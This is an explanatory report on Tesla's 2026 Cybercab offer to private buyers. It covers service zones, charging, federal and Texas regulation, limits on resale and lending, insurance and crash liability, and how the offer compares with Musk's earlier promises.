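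The last column should determine where an owner can use the car. Read literally, Elluswamy's statement would also include the Bay Area, since Tesla carries passengers there. But those cars have supervising drivers, and a Cybercab has no steering wheel for one to use.

Elluswamy's post describes what Tesla intends, but the contract leaves the company free to do less. In Houston or Tampa, a private Cybercab might be the first on the road, with no local fleet of the same model to show how well it performs there. Tesla could reasonably decide to run its own Cybercabs in those cities first. A buyer who wants to use the car outside Austin and Dallas should confirm that the personal-use map already includes their address, not just their city. Potter cites early coverage suggesting that the operating zones are smaller than Tesla's marketing maps imply.

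### A commute and a trip to San Antonio

Mesa Park, one of the north Austin neighborhoods that Tesla added in August, is about 12 miles from downtown. Both are in the taxi zone, so an owner who lives in Mesa Park and works downtown should be able to commute by Cybercab, provided the personal-use map matches the taxi map. The ride would take 36 minutes on city streets at an average of 20 miles an hour. A driver using the highway outside rush hour could make the trip in about half that time.

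On Saturday the same owner wants to visit San Antonio, about 80 miles to the southwest. The Cybercab cannot make the trip because the road between the two cities lies outside both cities' service areas, although the battery could easily cover the round trip. The owner needs a second car, a rental or a bus to reach San Antonio, and could then hail a Tesla taxi there.

Muller found that the initial sales agreements restrict road trips or make them subject to Tesla's approval. Tesla could later approve a route between cities, but the software would have to be able to drive it, since the owner can't. For now, an owner who moves from Austin to Dallas would have to ship the car by truck.

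### Charging

The Cybercab can charge only inside its service area, so it cannot use Tesla's fast chargers along the highways between cities, which are a major attraction of the company's other cars.

For most owners this shouldn't matter much. At the 165 watt-hours per mile reported earlier, five days of the Mesa Park commute would use about 20 kilowatt-hours, less than half the battery, so one overnight charge at home each week would be enough. An owner in an apartment without a charger would depend on public chargers inside the zone, and on the car being able to park itself at one.

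The published terms do not cover how a private owner would charge the car. When Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in 2024, Musk said it would have no plug and would charge wirelessly by parking over a pad. A pad would let the car charge without anyone there to plug it in, but the owner would need to buy and install one. Before ordering, a buyer may want to ask whether the delivered car accepts an ordinary Tesla plug, what home equipment it needs and which public chargers in the zone it can use.

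### Permission from Texas

Tesla's taxis are concentrated in Texas and Florida because those states have fewer regulatory obstacles, according to Kothari. Texas does require permission for commercial driverless service, but the process relies heavily on the company's own statements.

Senate Bill 2807 created that process, which took effect in late May 2026. An operator files with the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles through an online system for motor carriers and attests that its cars can drive at Level 4. It must also maintain insurance and an up-to-date list of its vehicles. Tesla had completed the process for its Model Y taxis months before the Cybercab arrived, so it could add the new cars to the same authorization, according to Teslarati.

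On 31 August, Tesla had 314 vehicles on the list, made up of 269 Model Ys and 45 Cybercabs. Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* (2026) cites The New York Times for the same total. Axios gave 420 a few days later. The 314 figure is safer for early September because its two parts add up, and the 420 may include Model Ys without driverless authorization. Both figures are now far out of date.

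An owner riding to work in their own Cybercab does not seem to need this authorization. Teslarati describes the framework as one for commercial operations, and the cars on the list belong to Tesla Robotaxi, LLC. This reasoning would not apply to an owner who carried paying passengers. Muller writes that it is still unclear how governments will regulate personally owned robotaxis, so Texas may write rules for them.

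Private cars are still subject to state rules in the meantime. A 2017 Texas law lets a car drive itself on public roads with no one at the controls, on conditions that include registration, insurance and compliance with federal safety standards. Because of that last condition, the federal dispute also matters in Texas.

The commercial rules could also affect private owners indirectly. If Texas suspended Tesla's authorization, the company would have to stop its driverless taxis there. The contract limits private use to areas that Tesla has enabled for Robotaxi operations, so Tesla could then close those areas to private cars, even if the state's order did not mention private cars.

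### How federal certification works

Car manufacturers in the United States certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA writes and which cover things such as brakes, mirrors and lights. NHTSA does not have to approve a new car before it goes on sale, but it can investigate afterwards if a certified car appears not to comply.

The standards assume a human driver. The braking standard, for instance, requires the driver to operate the main brakes with a foot control, and the Cybercab has no pedals. A manufacturer in this position can ask NHTSA for an exemption, as Amazon's Zoox did, winning approval in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Tesla certified the car itself without requesting an exemption.

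Tesla had a commercial reason to do that. Axios notes that an exemption would cap production, while Tesla has built the capacity to make 125,000 Cybercabs a year. A company running a modest taxi fleet might accept a cap, but it would rule out the mass-market car Musk has described.

Tesla says the Cybercab complies with all applicable federal standards. The company has not published its reasoning, but the argument probably depends on the word "applicable". A rule about where a driver puts their foot arguably has no purpose in a car with no driver, so a manufacturer could treat it as inapplicable and certify the car against everything else.

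This argument has some merit, since a pedal that no one is supposed to press would make nobody safer. But it also lets a manufacturer decide which safety rules count, and NHTSA's conduct suggests that the existing standards do apply. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the agency has begun eight revisions of its rules over the past year, including those on brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors, and that the existing standards stay in force until the revisions are finished. NHTSA would have less need to rewrite those standards if they plainly did not apply to driverless cars.

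### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

NHTSA opened its inquiry on 3 September, the day the Cybercab began carrying passengers. The inquiry, an audit query, examines how Tesla certified the car and what data it relied on. NHTSA's opening notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), says the agency will consider how far the certification depended on treating certain standards as inapplicable. Opening an audit query does not mean the agency has found a violation.

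The notice estimates that 1,000 cars are affected. Texas alone had more than that on its register by the end of November, and any cars sold to private buyers will add to the total. A finding about the lack of a brake pedal would presumably apply to every Cybercab of the same design, whoever owned it.

On 10 September the agency followed up by ordering Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) describes several. NHTSA asked how the car meets the requirement for a foot-operated brake. It also asked about mirrors, and about turn signals, which normally switch off when the driver turns the steering wheel back, and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car.

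The question about temporary controls could be the most awkward, because Tesla might have broken a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment if it certified a Cybercab with a pedal and steering wheel attached and then removed them. Teslarati reports that some early Cybercabs had temporary driver controls for collecting data, but that does not show that Tesla used them for certification. The agency's notice describes the car as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls, so the agency is evidently considering the possibility of removable ones.

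Tesla had until 30 September to answer. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. The public version of its response is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential business information. Companies often withhold technical details from such filings. The brake pedal question is more a matter of legal argument than of trade secrets, but because Tesla withheld everything, a buyer cannot judge whether it has a good answer.

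The investigation was still open on 3 December, when Levin reported on the shareholder meeting. Tesla can sell the Cybercab on its own certification unless NHTSA or a court rejects that certification. TechSpot accurately describes Tesla as selling the car before regulators have decided whether it can legally be on public roads, but this could imply that Tesla needs a decision first.

### What an adverse finding could mean for owners

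If NHTSA decided that the Cybercab violates a safety standard, federal law would normally require Tesla to notify owners and fix the problem for free. Tesla could repair the car, replace it, or refund the purchase price minus an allowance for depreciation. It could also contest the decision, or ask the agency to excuse the violation on the grounds that it has no real effect on safety.

Some violations would be easy to repair. Tesla could fix the turn signals with a software update and could probably add mirrors. A foot brake would be much harder to add, because Tesla would have to redesign a car built without one, and the brake would let an untrained passenger stop the car suddenly in traffic. If the agency insisted on one, a refund might be more practical. The refund rule refers to the price of the vehicle, so an owner might not get back the monthly fees.

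A recall does not automatically ban cars already on the road, and owners of ordinary cars often keep driving while they wait for a repair. A Cybercab owner might not be able to, because Tesla could close the service areas while it worked on a fix, and the Texas law's requirement of federal compliance would give it a reason to. Tesla would lose fares on its own cars, while private owners would lose the use of a car they had paid for. Buyers may want to ask Tesla beforehand whether the $299 fee stops if a regulator's decision takes the car out of use.

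That outcome seems less likely than a negotiated one. Zoox also began by certifying a car without manual controls, and NHTSA investigated that certification too. In August 2025 the agency closed the investigation and granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles. Xinhua reports that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, has said the agency fully supports the safe development of automated vehicles but must make sure that companies follow the law. An exemption or a new rule would let both sides claim success. But Zoox owned all its cars, so its case is a weak guide to how NHTSA would treat private buyers.

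### Musk's condition for expansion

In the post where he called the subscription fee too high, Musk also wrote that the Cybercab "will be available nationwide, as we receive regulatory approval". He gave no timetable and did not say which approval he meant. He probably meant mainly state approval, since NHTSA does not approve cars in advance. California is the clearest example, because Tesla would need permission to run cars there without a supervising driver.

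Approval alone would not make the car useful in a new place. Texas had few legal obstacles to expansion, yet Tesla left its Austin boundary unchanged for ten months while it collected more miles and refined the software. Someone in rural Texas still can't use a Cybercab at home, even though the state permits driverless cars.

"Available nationwide" could also mean only that people in every state may order a Cybercab. If the car were confined to separate zones in a few dozen cities, it still could not drive from one city to another. Tesla's plans for Las Vegas and Arizona would only add more such zones. Those plans concern its own taxis, and the company has not promised that private owners will be able to use the new areas from the first day.

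## What an owner may and may not do with the car

A Cybercab owner may ride in the car within its service area, alone or with one guest. The owner needs Tesla's permission for most other things people do with their cars, such as selling them, lending them or earning money with them. These limits come from the "initial" agreements that Muller summarized, so later buyers may get different terms.

Whether Tesla can later change a limit may depend on which agreement contains it. Under Tesla's *Motor Vehicle Order Agreement*, the standard contract for its other cars, the terms take effect on the day of the order. If the Cybercab's sales contract follows that model, Tesla can't tighten the resale rules afterwards, but someone who ordered in November would not automatically benefit if Tesla relaxed them in 2027. Tesla can change the subscription terms later and treat continued use as consent. The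 lending rule could be in either agreement, and Muller does not say which.

### Selling the car

An owner who sells or transfers a Cybercab without permission faces a penalty of at least $50,000, two-thirds more than the car cost.

Tesla can also disable the car remotely, which is probably the stronger deterrent. A second-hand buyer needs an Autonomy Subscription, which only Tesla sells, so the company can make a car sold without its permission nearly worthless without going to court. The new buyer would bear the loss, despite never having signed Tesla's contract and perhaps not knowing about it. Anyone offered a used Cybercab can reduce this risk by asking to see Tesla's written permission before paying.

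Schock reports that Tesla also has a right to buy the car back at a market value that it sets. No other account mentions this, so a buyer would need to check the contract for it. Tesla would not have to use this right. An owner would find the price hard to challenge, because market value normally comes from what other people pay, and nobody can sell a Cybercab without Tesla's consent.

Schock also lists a rule that only Tesla or an authorized provider may wrap the car, tint its windows or change its wheels. The rule is arguably reasonable, because the software depends on cameras that a careless installer could cover, and different wheels can change how a car brakes and turns.

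### The Cybertruck precedent

Tesla used a similar resale clause in 2023 for the Cybertruck, its electric pickup. APH Networks' *Tesla Reserves Right to Sue Cybertruck Buyers Who Resell the Vehicle* gives the wording. If an owner sold the truck within a year without permission, Tesla could ask a court to block the transfer or demand the greater of $50,000 and the sale price. Muller's phrase "at least $50,000" suggests that Tesla has reused this formula for the Cybercab.

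The Cybertruck clause was clearly meant to discourage buyers from reselling the truck for a quick profit. TechSpot noted that an early truck had just sold for $400,000 at auction, and the technology site BGR suggested that Tesla wanted first buyers who would keep the truck. Even an owner with permission to sell had to offer the truck to Tesla first, for the purchase price minus 25 cents a mile, according to the trade magazine IMPO.

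| | Cybertruck, 2023 | Cybercab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How long the limit lasts | One year | No end date reported |
| Sum owed for an unauthorized sale | $50,000 or the sale price, whichever is greater | At least $50,000 |
| Price if Tesla buys the car back | Purchase price minus 25 cents a mile | Market value, as determined by Tesla |
| Remote disabling | Not reported | Yes |

The biggest difference from the Cybertruck's terms is how long the resale limit lasts. A Cybertruck owner had to wait only a year, but if the Cybercab's limit has no end, an owner will still need permission to sell a worn-out car in 2036. The buy-back terms are also worse for the owner, who cannot work out the price in advance under the reported terms. The Cybertruck formula would give $27,990 for a Cybercab with 8,000 miles on it after a year.

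Quick resale for profit is also less of a risk with the Cybercab. A collector might pay extra for one of the first, but most people would not pay much over $29,990 for a car that works in only a few cities and costs $299 a month to use.

The news site Electrek reported that Tesla put the same $50,000 in its April 2026 contract for the last Model S and Model X cars. Tesla planned to sell only 350 of them, at $159,420 each, so the sum was less than a third of the price. Tesla seems to have kept the figure for the Cybercab, which costs less than a fifth as much, instead of working out what it would lose if an owner resold one. That could weaken its position in court.

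### Whether a court would enforce the $50,000

Texas law allows a seller and a buyer to agree in advance on the damages for breaking a contract. The amount must be reasonable given the expected or actual harm and how difficult that harm would be to prove. Courts treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and will not enforce it. The Texas Supreme Court has also refused to enforce agreed damages that turned out to be far above the actual loss. An owner who wanted to avoid the clause would have to prove that difference.

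If an owner sold the car to a neighbor for $28,000 after six months, Tesla would already have received the full price, and the neighbor would pay the same $299 a month. Tesla could argue that it had lost control of a pilot program and would have to support a customer it had not chosen. That harm is real, and Tesla's case is helped by how hard it is to measure, but it is difficult to see how it comes to $50,000. A court would probably not award the full sum. Tesla would have a better claim against someone who sold one of the first cars to a collector for $150,000.

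Another state's law might govern a Texan's contract, though most states use much the same test. Texas does not let carmakers sell directly to customers, and Tesla's standard order contract has in the past applied the law of the nearest state where the company holds a license to sell. The dispute might also never reach a court. Tesla's FSD agreement sends disputes to arbitration, a private process with very limited rights of appeal, and the Cybercab agreements may do the same.

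Past disputes offer little guidance on whether a carmaker would win a suit against an owner. According to BGR, Ford sued the wrestler and actor John Cena for selling a GT supercar soon after delivery, although he had agreed to keep it for 24 months. The case ended in a settlement.

### Lending the car and sending it out empty

Owners generally cannot lend out a Cybercab without riding along. Muller reports that Tesla can authorize exceptions through its app, but does not say who qualifies or how quickly Tesla answers.

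An owner at home might want to send the car to collect a spouse from work. The car would drive there empty and return with only the spouse, so the owner would never be aboard. Muller lists such trips among the freedoms that the agreements restrict or make subject to approval, so this one seems to need an exception. A couple buying the car together might avoid the problem by putting both names on the order, but it is unclear whether both would count as owners.

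An owner's teenage child might not be allowed to ride alone. Tesla's *FSD Supervised Rideshare Terms of Service*, which cover its rides with a human driver, require passengers aged 13 to 17 to have an adult customer with them for the whole ride. If Tesla applied the same rule to private Cybercabs, a parent could not send a 16-year-old to school alone in the family's car, although many 16-year-olds in Texas may legally drive themselves. Tesla might eventually relax the rule, since Waymo already offers accounts for teenagers in some places.

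The lending rule for adults may exist because a borrower would not have accepted Tesla's terms, which taxi passengers accept in the app before they ride. That is a likelier reason than safety, which does not fully explain the rule. Any adult in Austin with the Robotaxi app can ride alone in one of Tesla's own Cybercabs without training, so an owner's sister should be able to manage it too. The rule also makes it harder for an owner to run an unofficial taxi, because Tesla cannot easily tell a friend from a paying customer. Both problems seem manageable if the borrower registers in the app, and Tesla may have designed the exceptions for that purpose.

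### Earning money with the car

TechSpot says the terms rule out using the car for ride-hailing, delivery work or Tesla's own network, while Muller and EconoTimes say that owners need Tesla's authorization for such uses. EconoTimes adds rental platforms to the list. There is no sign that Tesla has authorized any private owner yet, so both versions amount to a ban for now.

Owners can't yet add their cars to Tesla's Robotaxi network, but Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, has suggested that they might be able to in the second quarter of 2027, according to TechSpot. The contract doesn't commit Tesla to that date, so a buyer shouldn't count on it. Even if Tesla kept to it, an owner who took delivery in late December would make three to six monthly payments, or about $900 to $1,800, before the network opened.

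Tesla has not published the share of each fare it would keep, so nobody can yet say what an owner would earn. If an owner cleared $10 a ride after charging, cleaning and Tesla's share, the first 30 rides each month would only cover the subscription. The owner would also need insurance for paid rides, which ordinary personal policies usually exclude.

Lambert (2026), in *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one*, doubts that Cybercabs would earn much money. The article is about Tesla's pitch to fleet buyers, which Lambert compares to the one that bankrupted MisterGreen, a Dutch leasing company. The argument has some merit, since Tesla intends to keep the vast majority of Cybercabs. But companies also sell profitable assets to raise money and grow faster, so a sale alone does not prove that the cars lose money. If Lambert is right, the commercial ban costs owners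 less than it appears to.

Tesla announced a similar ban in 2016, when it said that owners of its future self-driving cars could share them with friends and family but could not use them to earn money through rivals such as Uber and Lyft. Teslarati asked at the time whether a customer really owns a car if Tesla can dictate its use. The Cybercab terms are stricter on lending than the 2016 policy, because owners now need Tesla's approval to share the car with family unless they ride along.

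### Moving away, and leaving the car to an heir

An owner who moves from Austin to Denver, where Tesla has no service, would have a car that cannot drive. Canceling the subscription would save $299 a month, but the owner would still have $29,990 tied up in the car. The owner could store it until service arrives, ask permission to sell it, or hope that Tesla buys it back. None of the published accounts mentions a right to sell after moving away.

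Tesla has a good reason to agree in such a case, because a Cybercab brings in $3,588 a year in fees when it is in use and nothing when it is in storage. The same reason applies when an owner just wants to sell after a year. Tesla might refuse during the pilot, when it wants to know every user, but later it will probably allow most sales, perhaps for a fee. The owner still depends on Tesla's decision, and the reports give no deadline for it.

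An heir's position is less clear. When an owner dies, the car passes to someone else without a sale, but that could still count as a "transfer". A court would be unlikely to make the estate pay $50,000 because the owner had died. The heir would still need a subscription, and Tesla could presumably refuse one or insist on its current terms. Divorce raises the same problem if a judge awards the car to the spouse who did not order it. The published summaries mention neither case. Until Tesla clarifies the rule, an owner could ask it to confirm in writing that a spouse or child may take over the car.

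### Insuring a car that nobody drives

Owners must buy their own insurance, even though they cannot drive the car. Texas requires liability cover of at least $30,000 for each injured person, $60,000 for all injuries in a crash and $25,000 for damage to property. Owners will probably also want cover for theft, hail and other damage to the car.

None of the reports on the offer names an insurer that will cover a private Cybercab. Tesla's insurance business is the obvious candidate, since it already sells policies in Texas, but the company doesn't appear to have announced one for the Cybercab. The car cannot legally use the road without insurance, so a buyer should get a written quote before paying the $1,000 deposit.

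An insurer would have trouble setting the premium. It normally looks at the driver's age and record, which are almost no help in predicting how Tesla's software drives. It would need crash rates for the Cybercab instead, but Schock notes there is no independent safety data yet on Tesla's unsupervised driving, so early premiums could be high even if the car turns out to be safe.

The resale clause could also complicate insurance. When a crash damages a car beyond repair, the insurer usually pays the owner, takes over the title and sells the wreck for parts. This is also a transfer, so it seems to need Tesla's permission under the reported terms. Tesla would probably give it, but an insurer may want that permission written into the contract before offering a policy.

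### Who is responsible after a crash

The 2017 Texas law that allows driverless cars treats the owner of the "automated driving system" as the car's operator while the system is driving, but only for applying traffic laws. The Tesla group is the operator of its own taxis, because it owns both the cars and the software. It is less clear who operates a private Cybercab, because the law defines the system as hardware and software together, and the buyer owns the cameras and computer but only subscribes to the software. Tesla has the better claim to being the operator, since only it can change how the car drives. Still, if police stopped a private Cybercab for speeding, it would not be obvious whom to ticket.

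Tesla's terms for FSD make the driver responsible for speeding, tolls and parking violations. A Cybercab owner could reasonably pay for tolls and parking too, because the owner chooses the destination. Charging the owner for speeding would be much less fair, because no passenger can prevent it.

If a Cybercab runs a red light while its owner is asleep inside and injures another driver, the owner's insurer could refuse to pay and tell the injured driver to pursue Tesla. Liability insurance generally pays only when the policyholder is legally responsible, and in Texas, owning a car does not by itself make someone responsible for a crash. Such a crash is plausible, since Anderson quotes the British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson as saying that a Cybercab taxi "seemingly went through some red lights" during a ride.

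The injured driver would then have to show that Tesla was negligent or that its product was defective. To prove a design defect in Texas, a claimant must generally show that a safer design was available, which here would mean paying experts to examine the driving software. That might be worthwhile after a serious injury, but not for a $4,000 repair. The owner's insurer may pay small claims and then try to recover the money from Tesla. A 2018 British law requires roughly this arrangement for self-driving cars, but Texas has no equivalent, so owners and victims there will have to rely on insurers choosing to do it.

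An owner can still be at fault. Someone who ignored a warning about a faulty camera, or had an unauthorized shop tint the windows, would have a weaker defense after a crash. The planned tool for freeing a stuck car could also shift responsibility to the owner. An owner who hits a gate while using it may have to pay for the damage, whereas Tesla would probably be at fault if its own employee hit the gate while moving the car remotely.

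Tesla could remove much of this doubt by promising to pay for crashes that its software causes. The reported terms include no such promise, and Muller treats the division of liability between Tesla and the owner as an open question. A clause limiting the owner's claims against Tesla would not settle the question, because an injured pedestrian never agreed to the contract.

### Whether this is ownership

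Several critics think the word "owner" no longer fits. Schock writes that the buyer gets something closer to a conditional right of use. Fix (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a car you can't drive*, asks what happens to people's freedom when they no longer control the vehicle. Anderson likens needing a subscription to use a car to an episode of the dystopian television series "Black Mirror".

A Cybercab owner has less freedom than most people who lease a car. People who lease can normally lend the car to a spouse, drive it to another state, and return it at the end of the lease without having to find a buyer. A Cybercab owner needs Tesla's agreement to do any of these things, yet bears the full loss if the car falls in value.

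Tesla has good reasons to keep close control of the first cars. The first sales are a pilot, and the software for freeing a private owner's car was still unfinished on 3 December. If one of the first owners sold the car to someone in Tampa, Tesla would have to support an inexperienced owner far from its base. It also needs to know who has each car in case the federal inquiry leads to a recall. Some people welcome limits on resale for a different reason. When an Electrek article called a similar Tesla clause "elitist", a reader replied that scalpers were a huge problem and any attempt to stop them deserved consideration.

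These reasons support a temporary limit on resale, and perhaps registration for borrowers, but they do not explain a limit with no end date or a penalty larger than the price of the car. Tesla could limit resale for one year, as it did with the Cybertruck, and let owners name a spouse and an heir when they order, without making the pilot less safe.

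## How the offer compares with Tesla's earlier promises

Tesla has kept to the price Musk gave for the Cybercab in 2024, and it may still meet the deadline he later accepted for selling one. But almost nobody can buy the car yet, and an owner cannot earn money with it, although the chance to do so was a large part of the original pitch.

### October 2024: a car people could buy

Musk presented the Cybercab on 10 October 2024 at "We, Robot", a Tesla event at the Warner Bros. studios in Burbank, California. He told the crowd "you will be able to buy one" and "we expect the cost to be below $30,000", according to the transcript *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on the Cybercab* (2024). He did not say when sales would start.

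A little later, Musk gave a date for production. He said Tesla expected to be making the car in 2026, admitted that he tends to be optimistic about timing, and then said "before 2027, let me put it that way." New Atlas' *Wrap*, a set of notes written during the event, has the same wording. Musk also said Tesla would build the car "in very high volume", but gave no date for that.

"Before 2027" was a promise about production, though later accounts, including Malik's, often treat it as a promise about sales. Fortune also reported it at the time as the date the car would reach the market. The mistake is easy to make because Musk had also said that people would be able to buy the car. He did not commit to selling it in 2026 until sixteen months later.

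He said more about income. He argued that most cars sit idle nearly all the time, so a self-driving car might be used, and be worth, five or ten times as much. Owners could let theirs carry paying passengers when they didn't need it. An Uber or Lyft driver could instead look after 10 or 20 Cybercabs "like a shepherd tends their flock". Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that Musk hoped people could add their own Teslas to the fleet in 2026 while they were on vacation, much as they might list a home on Airbnb. That remark covered Teslas in general, but it is the closest he came to giving a date.

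Musk also expected the Cybercab to cost about 20 cents a mile to run, "probably over time". A private owner would have to drive roughly 21,000 miles a year inside one metropolitan area to bring the combined cost of the subscription and electricity down to 20 cents a mile. A taxi that works all day could cover that distance, which suggests that Musk's figure was always for taxis.

### February and June 2026: a deadline for a sale

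In January 2026 Musk lowered expectations about volume. He warned that production would start slowly because almost everything in the car was new (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts 'agonizingly slow' Cybercab and Optimus rollout*).

Musk made the firm promise on 17 February, when the first production Cybercab left the line in Texas. Dillon Loomis, an influencer, asked him on X to confirm that Tesla meant to "sell a Cybercab to a customer for $30k or less" before 2027. Musk replied only "Yes", according to Finviz. Tesla North's *Elon Musk Confirms $30,000 Cybercab Sales Set to Begin Before 2027* (2026) adds that he told another account "It's gonna happen".

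This is the best statement to hold Tesla to, because it specifies a sale, a maximum price and a deadline. It is also quite narrow. Loomis asked about "a customer", so one sale would be enough, and neither Loomis nor Musk mentioned a subscription or where the car would work. Drive Tesla Canada's *Elon Musk Confirms Cybercab Deliveries Under $30,000 Before 2027* refers to "deliveries" instead of a sale, a slightly stronger promise than Musk made.

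Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of engineering, reportedly said on 30 June that a customer would be able to buy a Cybercab for under $30,000 within six months. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from Whole Mars Catalog, an X account run by a Tesla enthusiast who was in the room. Basenor's *Tesla Cybercab Under $30K in Six Months*, a post on the blog of an accessories seller, repeated the comments. Basenor considered the six-month window much more concrete than anything Tesla had officially published. But six months from 30 June is 30 December, so even if the quotation is accurate, Moravy was only repeating the deadline that Musk had accepted in February.

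### October 2026: customers soon, but not many

On the earnings call of 21 October, Moravy said "we're trying to get to customers by the end of this year", which is weaker than Musk's "Yes". *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) gives a longer version of the answer, in which Moravy said Tesla would "start small this year" and expand as it learned about delivery and ownership.

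Reporters disagreed about who the customers would be. Moon (2026), in *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year*, thought Moravy meant other transport companies, a reasonable guess because Tesla had been collecting inquiries from fleet buyers since September. Dow and Hogan thought he meant private individuals, and the November invitations proved them right.

Musk then narrowed the plan on the same call. "The vast majority of the Cybercab stuff will be essentially Tesla-owned," he said, and he described the Model 3, the Model Y and the planned Roadster sports car as the vehicles people would want to own. Hogan thought this differed from the vision Musk had promoted for years, in which a privately owned Tesla would pay for itself by giving rides.

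Dow's main objection was that buyers would get a car with no steering wheel and no software to drive it, since Tesla did not expect to offer unsupervised driving on customers' cars until mid-2027. Tesla largely answered this in the November offer by giving Cybercab owners unsupervised driving inside the zones where the taxis already run, but the objection still holds outside those zones.

### Promise and offer, item by item

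The last column gives the position on 7 December 2026.

| Item | What Tesla had said | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Production before 2027 (October 2024); a sale before 2027 (February 2026) | Orders since 13 November; deliveries estimated for December | Production met; sale undecided |
| Price | Below $30,000 | $29,990 before tax | Met |
| Compulsory fee | Nothing | $299 a month | No promise to test; future level undecided |
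| Who can buy | "You will be able to buy one" | Customers whom Tesla invites | Met in part |
| Where the car works | No limit given for the Cybercab; unsupervised driving to begin in Texas and California | Only inside mapped zones that Tesla sets and can change | Met in part |
| Income for the owner | Paid rides with one car or a "flock" | None without Tesla's authorization | Dropped from this offer; undecided for later |
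| Number of cars | "Very high volume" | "A few" private sales in December; most cars for Tesla's own fleet | Undecided |

Price is the promise Tesla has most clearly kept. Tech Brew's *Tesla's long-awaited robotaxi reveal prompts skepticism about tech, timelines* (2024) quoted Paul Miller, a Forrester analyst, who thought a launch near $30,000 implausible this decade unless Tesla had outside subsidies or lost money on every car. Tesla has now named that price, about three years before the decade ends. Miller could still be right about the economics, because Tesla might be selling the car at a loss and recovering the money through the subscription. Tesla would still have kept its price promise, but the loss would help explain why the subscription fee is compulsory.

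The fee doesn't break a promise, because Musk, as TechSpot notes, didn't mention a subscription in 2024. But a listener could fairly have assumed that $30,000 would buy a working car, and leaving a cost of $3,588 a year out of a sales pitch is a serious omission.

"Dropped" may prove too harsh a word for the promise of income if customers' cars can join the taxi network in the second quarter of 2027, the date TechSpot attributes to Elluswamy. But Potter gives that quarter as Elluswamy's target for releasing unsupervised driving software for customers' cars, and in Dow's account of the October call, Tesla was also answering a question about software. TechSpot may have confused the two, or Tesla may intend to do both at once, since a privately owned Model Y could not work as a driverless taxi without that software. The date is better supported for the software than for the income.

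The number of cars is hard to compare with Tesla's earlier promises because Musk never said how many Tesla would build by when. Private buyers will get few cars because Tesla is choosing to limit sales while it works out how to support cars that other people own. The slow start Musk warned of in January doesn't explain the limit, since by this autumn Tesla was building Cybercabs faster than it could put them into service as taxis.

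### Orders, sales and usable cars

Whether Tesla keeps the February promise depends partly on what counts as selling a car.

| Test | Position on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tesla takes orders at under $30,000 | Passed on 13 November |
| A buyer pays in full and becomes the owner | No reported case; possible in December |
| An owner receives a car that is ready to use | No reported case; depends on software that was unfinished on 3 December |
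| Any member of the public can order one | Not before 2027, on Musk's own estimate |

A $1,000 deposit only reserves a car, so taking orders is not enough to show that Tesla has sold any. Under American commercial law, a sale happens when ownership passes from seller to buyer for a price. Ownership normally passes when the seller delivers the goods, unless the two sides agree otherwise.

Tesla and a buyer could agree to complete the sale before delivery. Suppose a customer in Austin pays the full $29,990 and signs the papers on 30 December, but Tesla asks to keep the car until it has finished the software for freeing it when it gets stuck. Tesla would have sold a Cybercab to a customer for less than $30,000 before 2027, as Loomis put it, but the customer would not yet have the car.

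A fairer test is whether the owner can use the car for an ordinary trip inside the service area without a Tesla employee standing by. That is roughly what people expect when they buy a car, and it leaves out things Tesla never promised, such as driving across the country. Opening sales to everyone would be a reasonable test of Musk's remark that "you will be able to buy one", but he gave no date, so Tesla cannot fail that test this year.

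### The Brownlee wager

The head-shaving bet between Musk and Brownlee depends on the same distinctions. In a video after the 2024 event, Brownlee said of Tesla's promise of a Cybercab for under $30,000 before 2027, "There's no way they're actually going to be ..." He did not say whether Tesla had to sell one, ship one or put one in every showroom.

Carscoops' *Tesla May Be About To Lose A Bet* (2026), published in September, calls the bet "one-sided", and it is, because Musk loses nothing if Tesla misses the date. The two men also never agreed on terms. Brownlee set them out more fully in a later video, saying that the car had to ship, and to regular people. If he added those conditions after Musk took up the bet in February, Musk can fairly say that he never accepted them.

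Musk's case is that Tesla has set a price of $29,990 and taken orders, and that once it delivers a car it will have done what Brownlee said it couldn't. When Brownlee did not concede in November, Musk called him "a chicken".

Brownlee pointed out that Tesla had not delivered any cars, that only invited people could order, and that the car worked only inside Tesla's zones. The first objection is enough on its own until Tesla delivers a car. The objection about zones is much weaker, and Brownlee admitted that it was not part of the original bet. Landymore also reports the objection that Tesla restricts the car to private use, when earning fares was supposed to be its main attraction. That is a good criticism of the product, but it doesn't affect the bet, which was about a price and a date.

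Renesis mentions critics who say the compulsory $299 monthly subscription makes the price misleading. The subscription probably doesn't spare Brownlee from shaving his head. The purchase price of $29,990 before tax includes the first month, so a buyer does get a working car for under $30,000, if only for a month.

The invitations are Brownlee's best remaining argument if Tesla delivers on time, because Tesla chose the buyers and Brownlee is one of them. By 23 November, Brownlee had said he would "honor the spirit of the bet" if the Cybercab shipped by December, which suggests he was preparing to lose. Under his original wording, Musk should win if one paying customer has a working car by 31 December. The later terms would also require Tesla's chosen buyers to count as regular people.

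Brownlee has also ordered a Cybercab. He plans to donate to cancer research in January whether or not he shaves his head, according to Carscoops.

### A timetable that mostly held

By Tesla's standards, the Cybercab is close to schedule. In 2019 Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road by 2020, but none had appeared by then. Tesla announced the Cybertruck that year at $39,900, with production due in 2021. Customers received the first ones in November 2023, when the cheapest version listed was $60,990. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Will Sell Cybercab to Customers for $30,000* (2026) cited the Cybertruck's price and years of missed self-driving targets as reasons to doubt the Cybercab.

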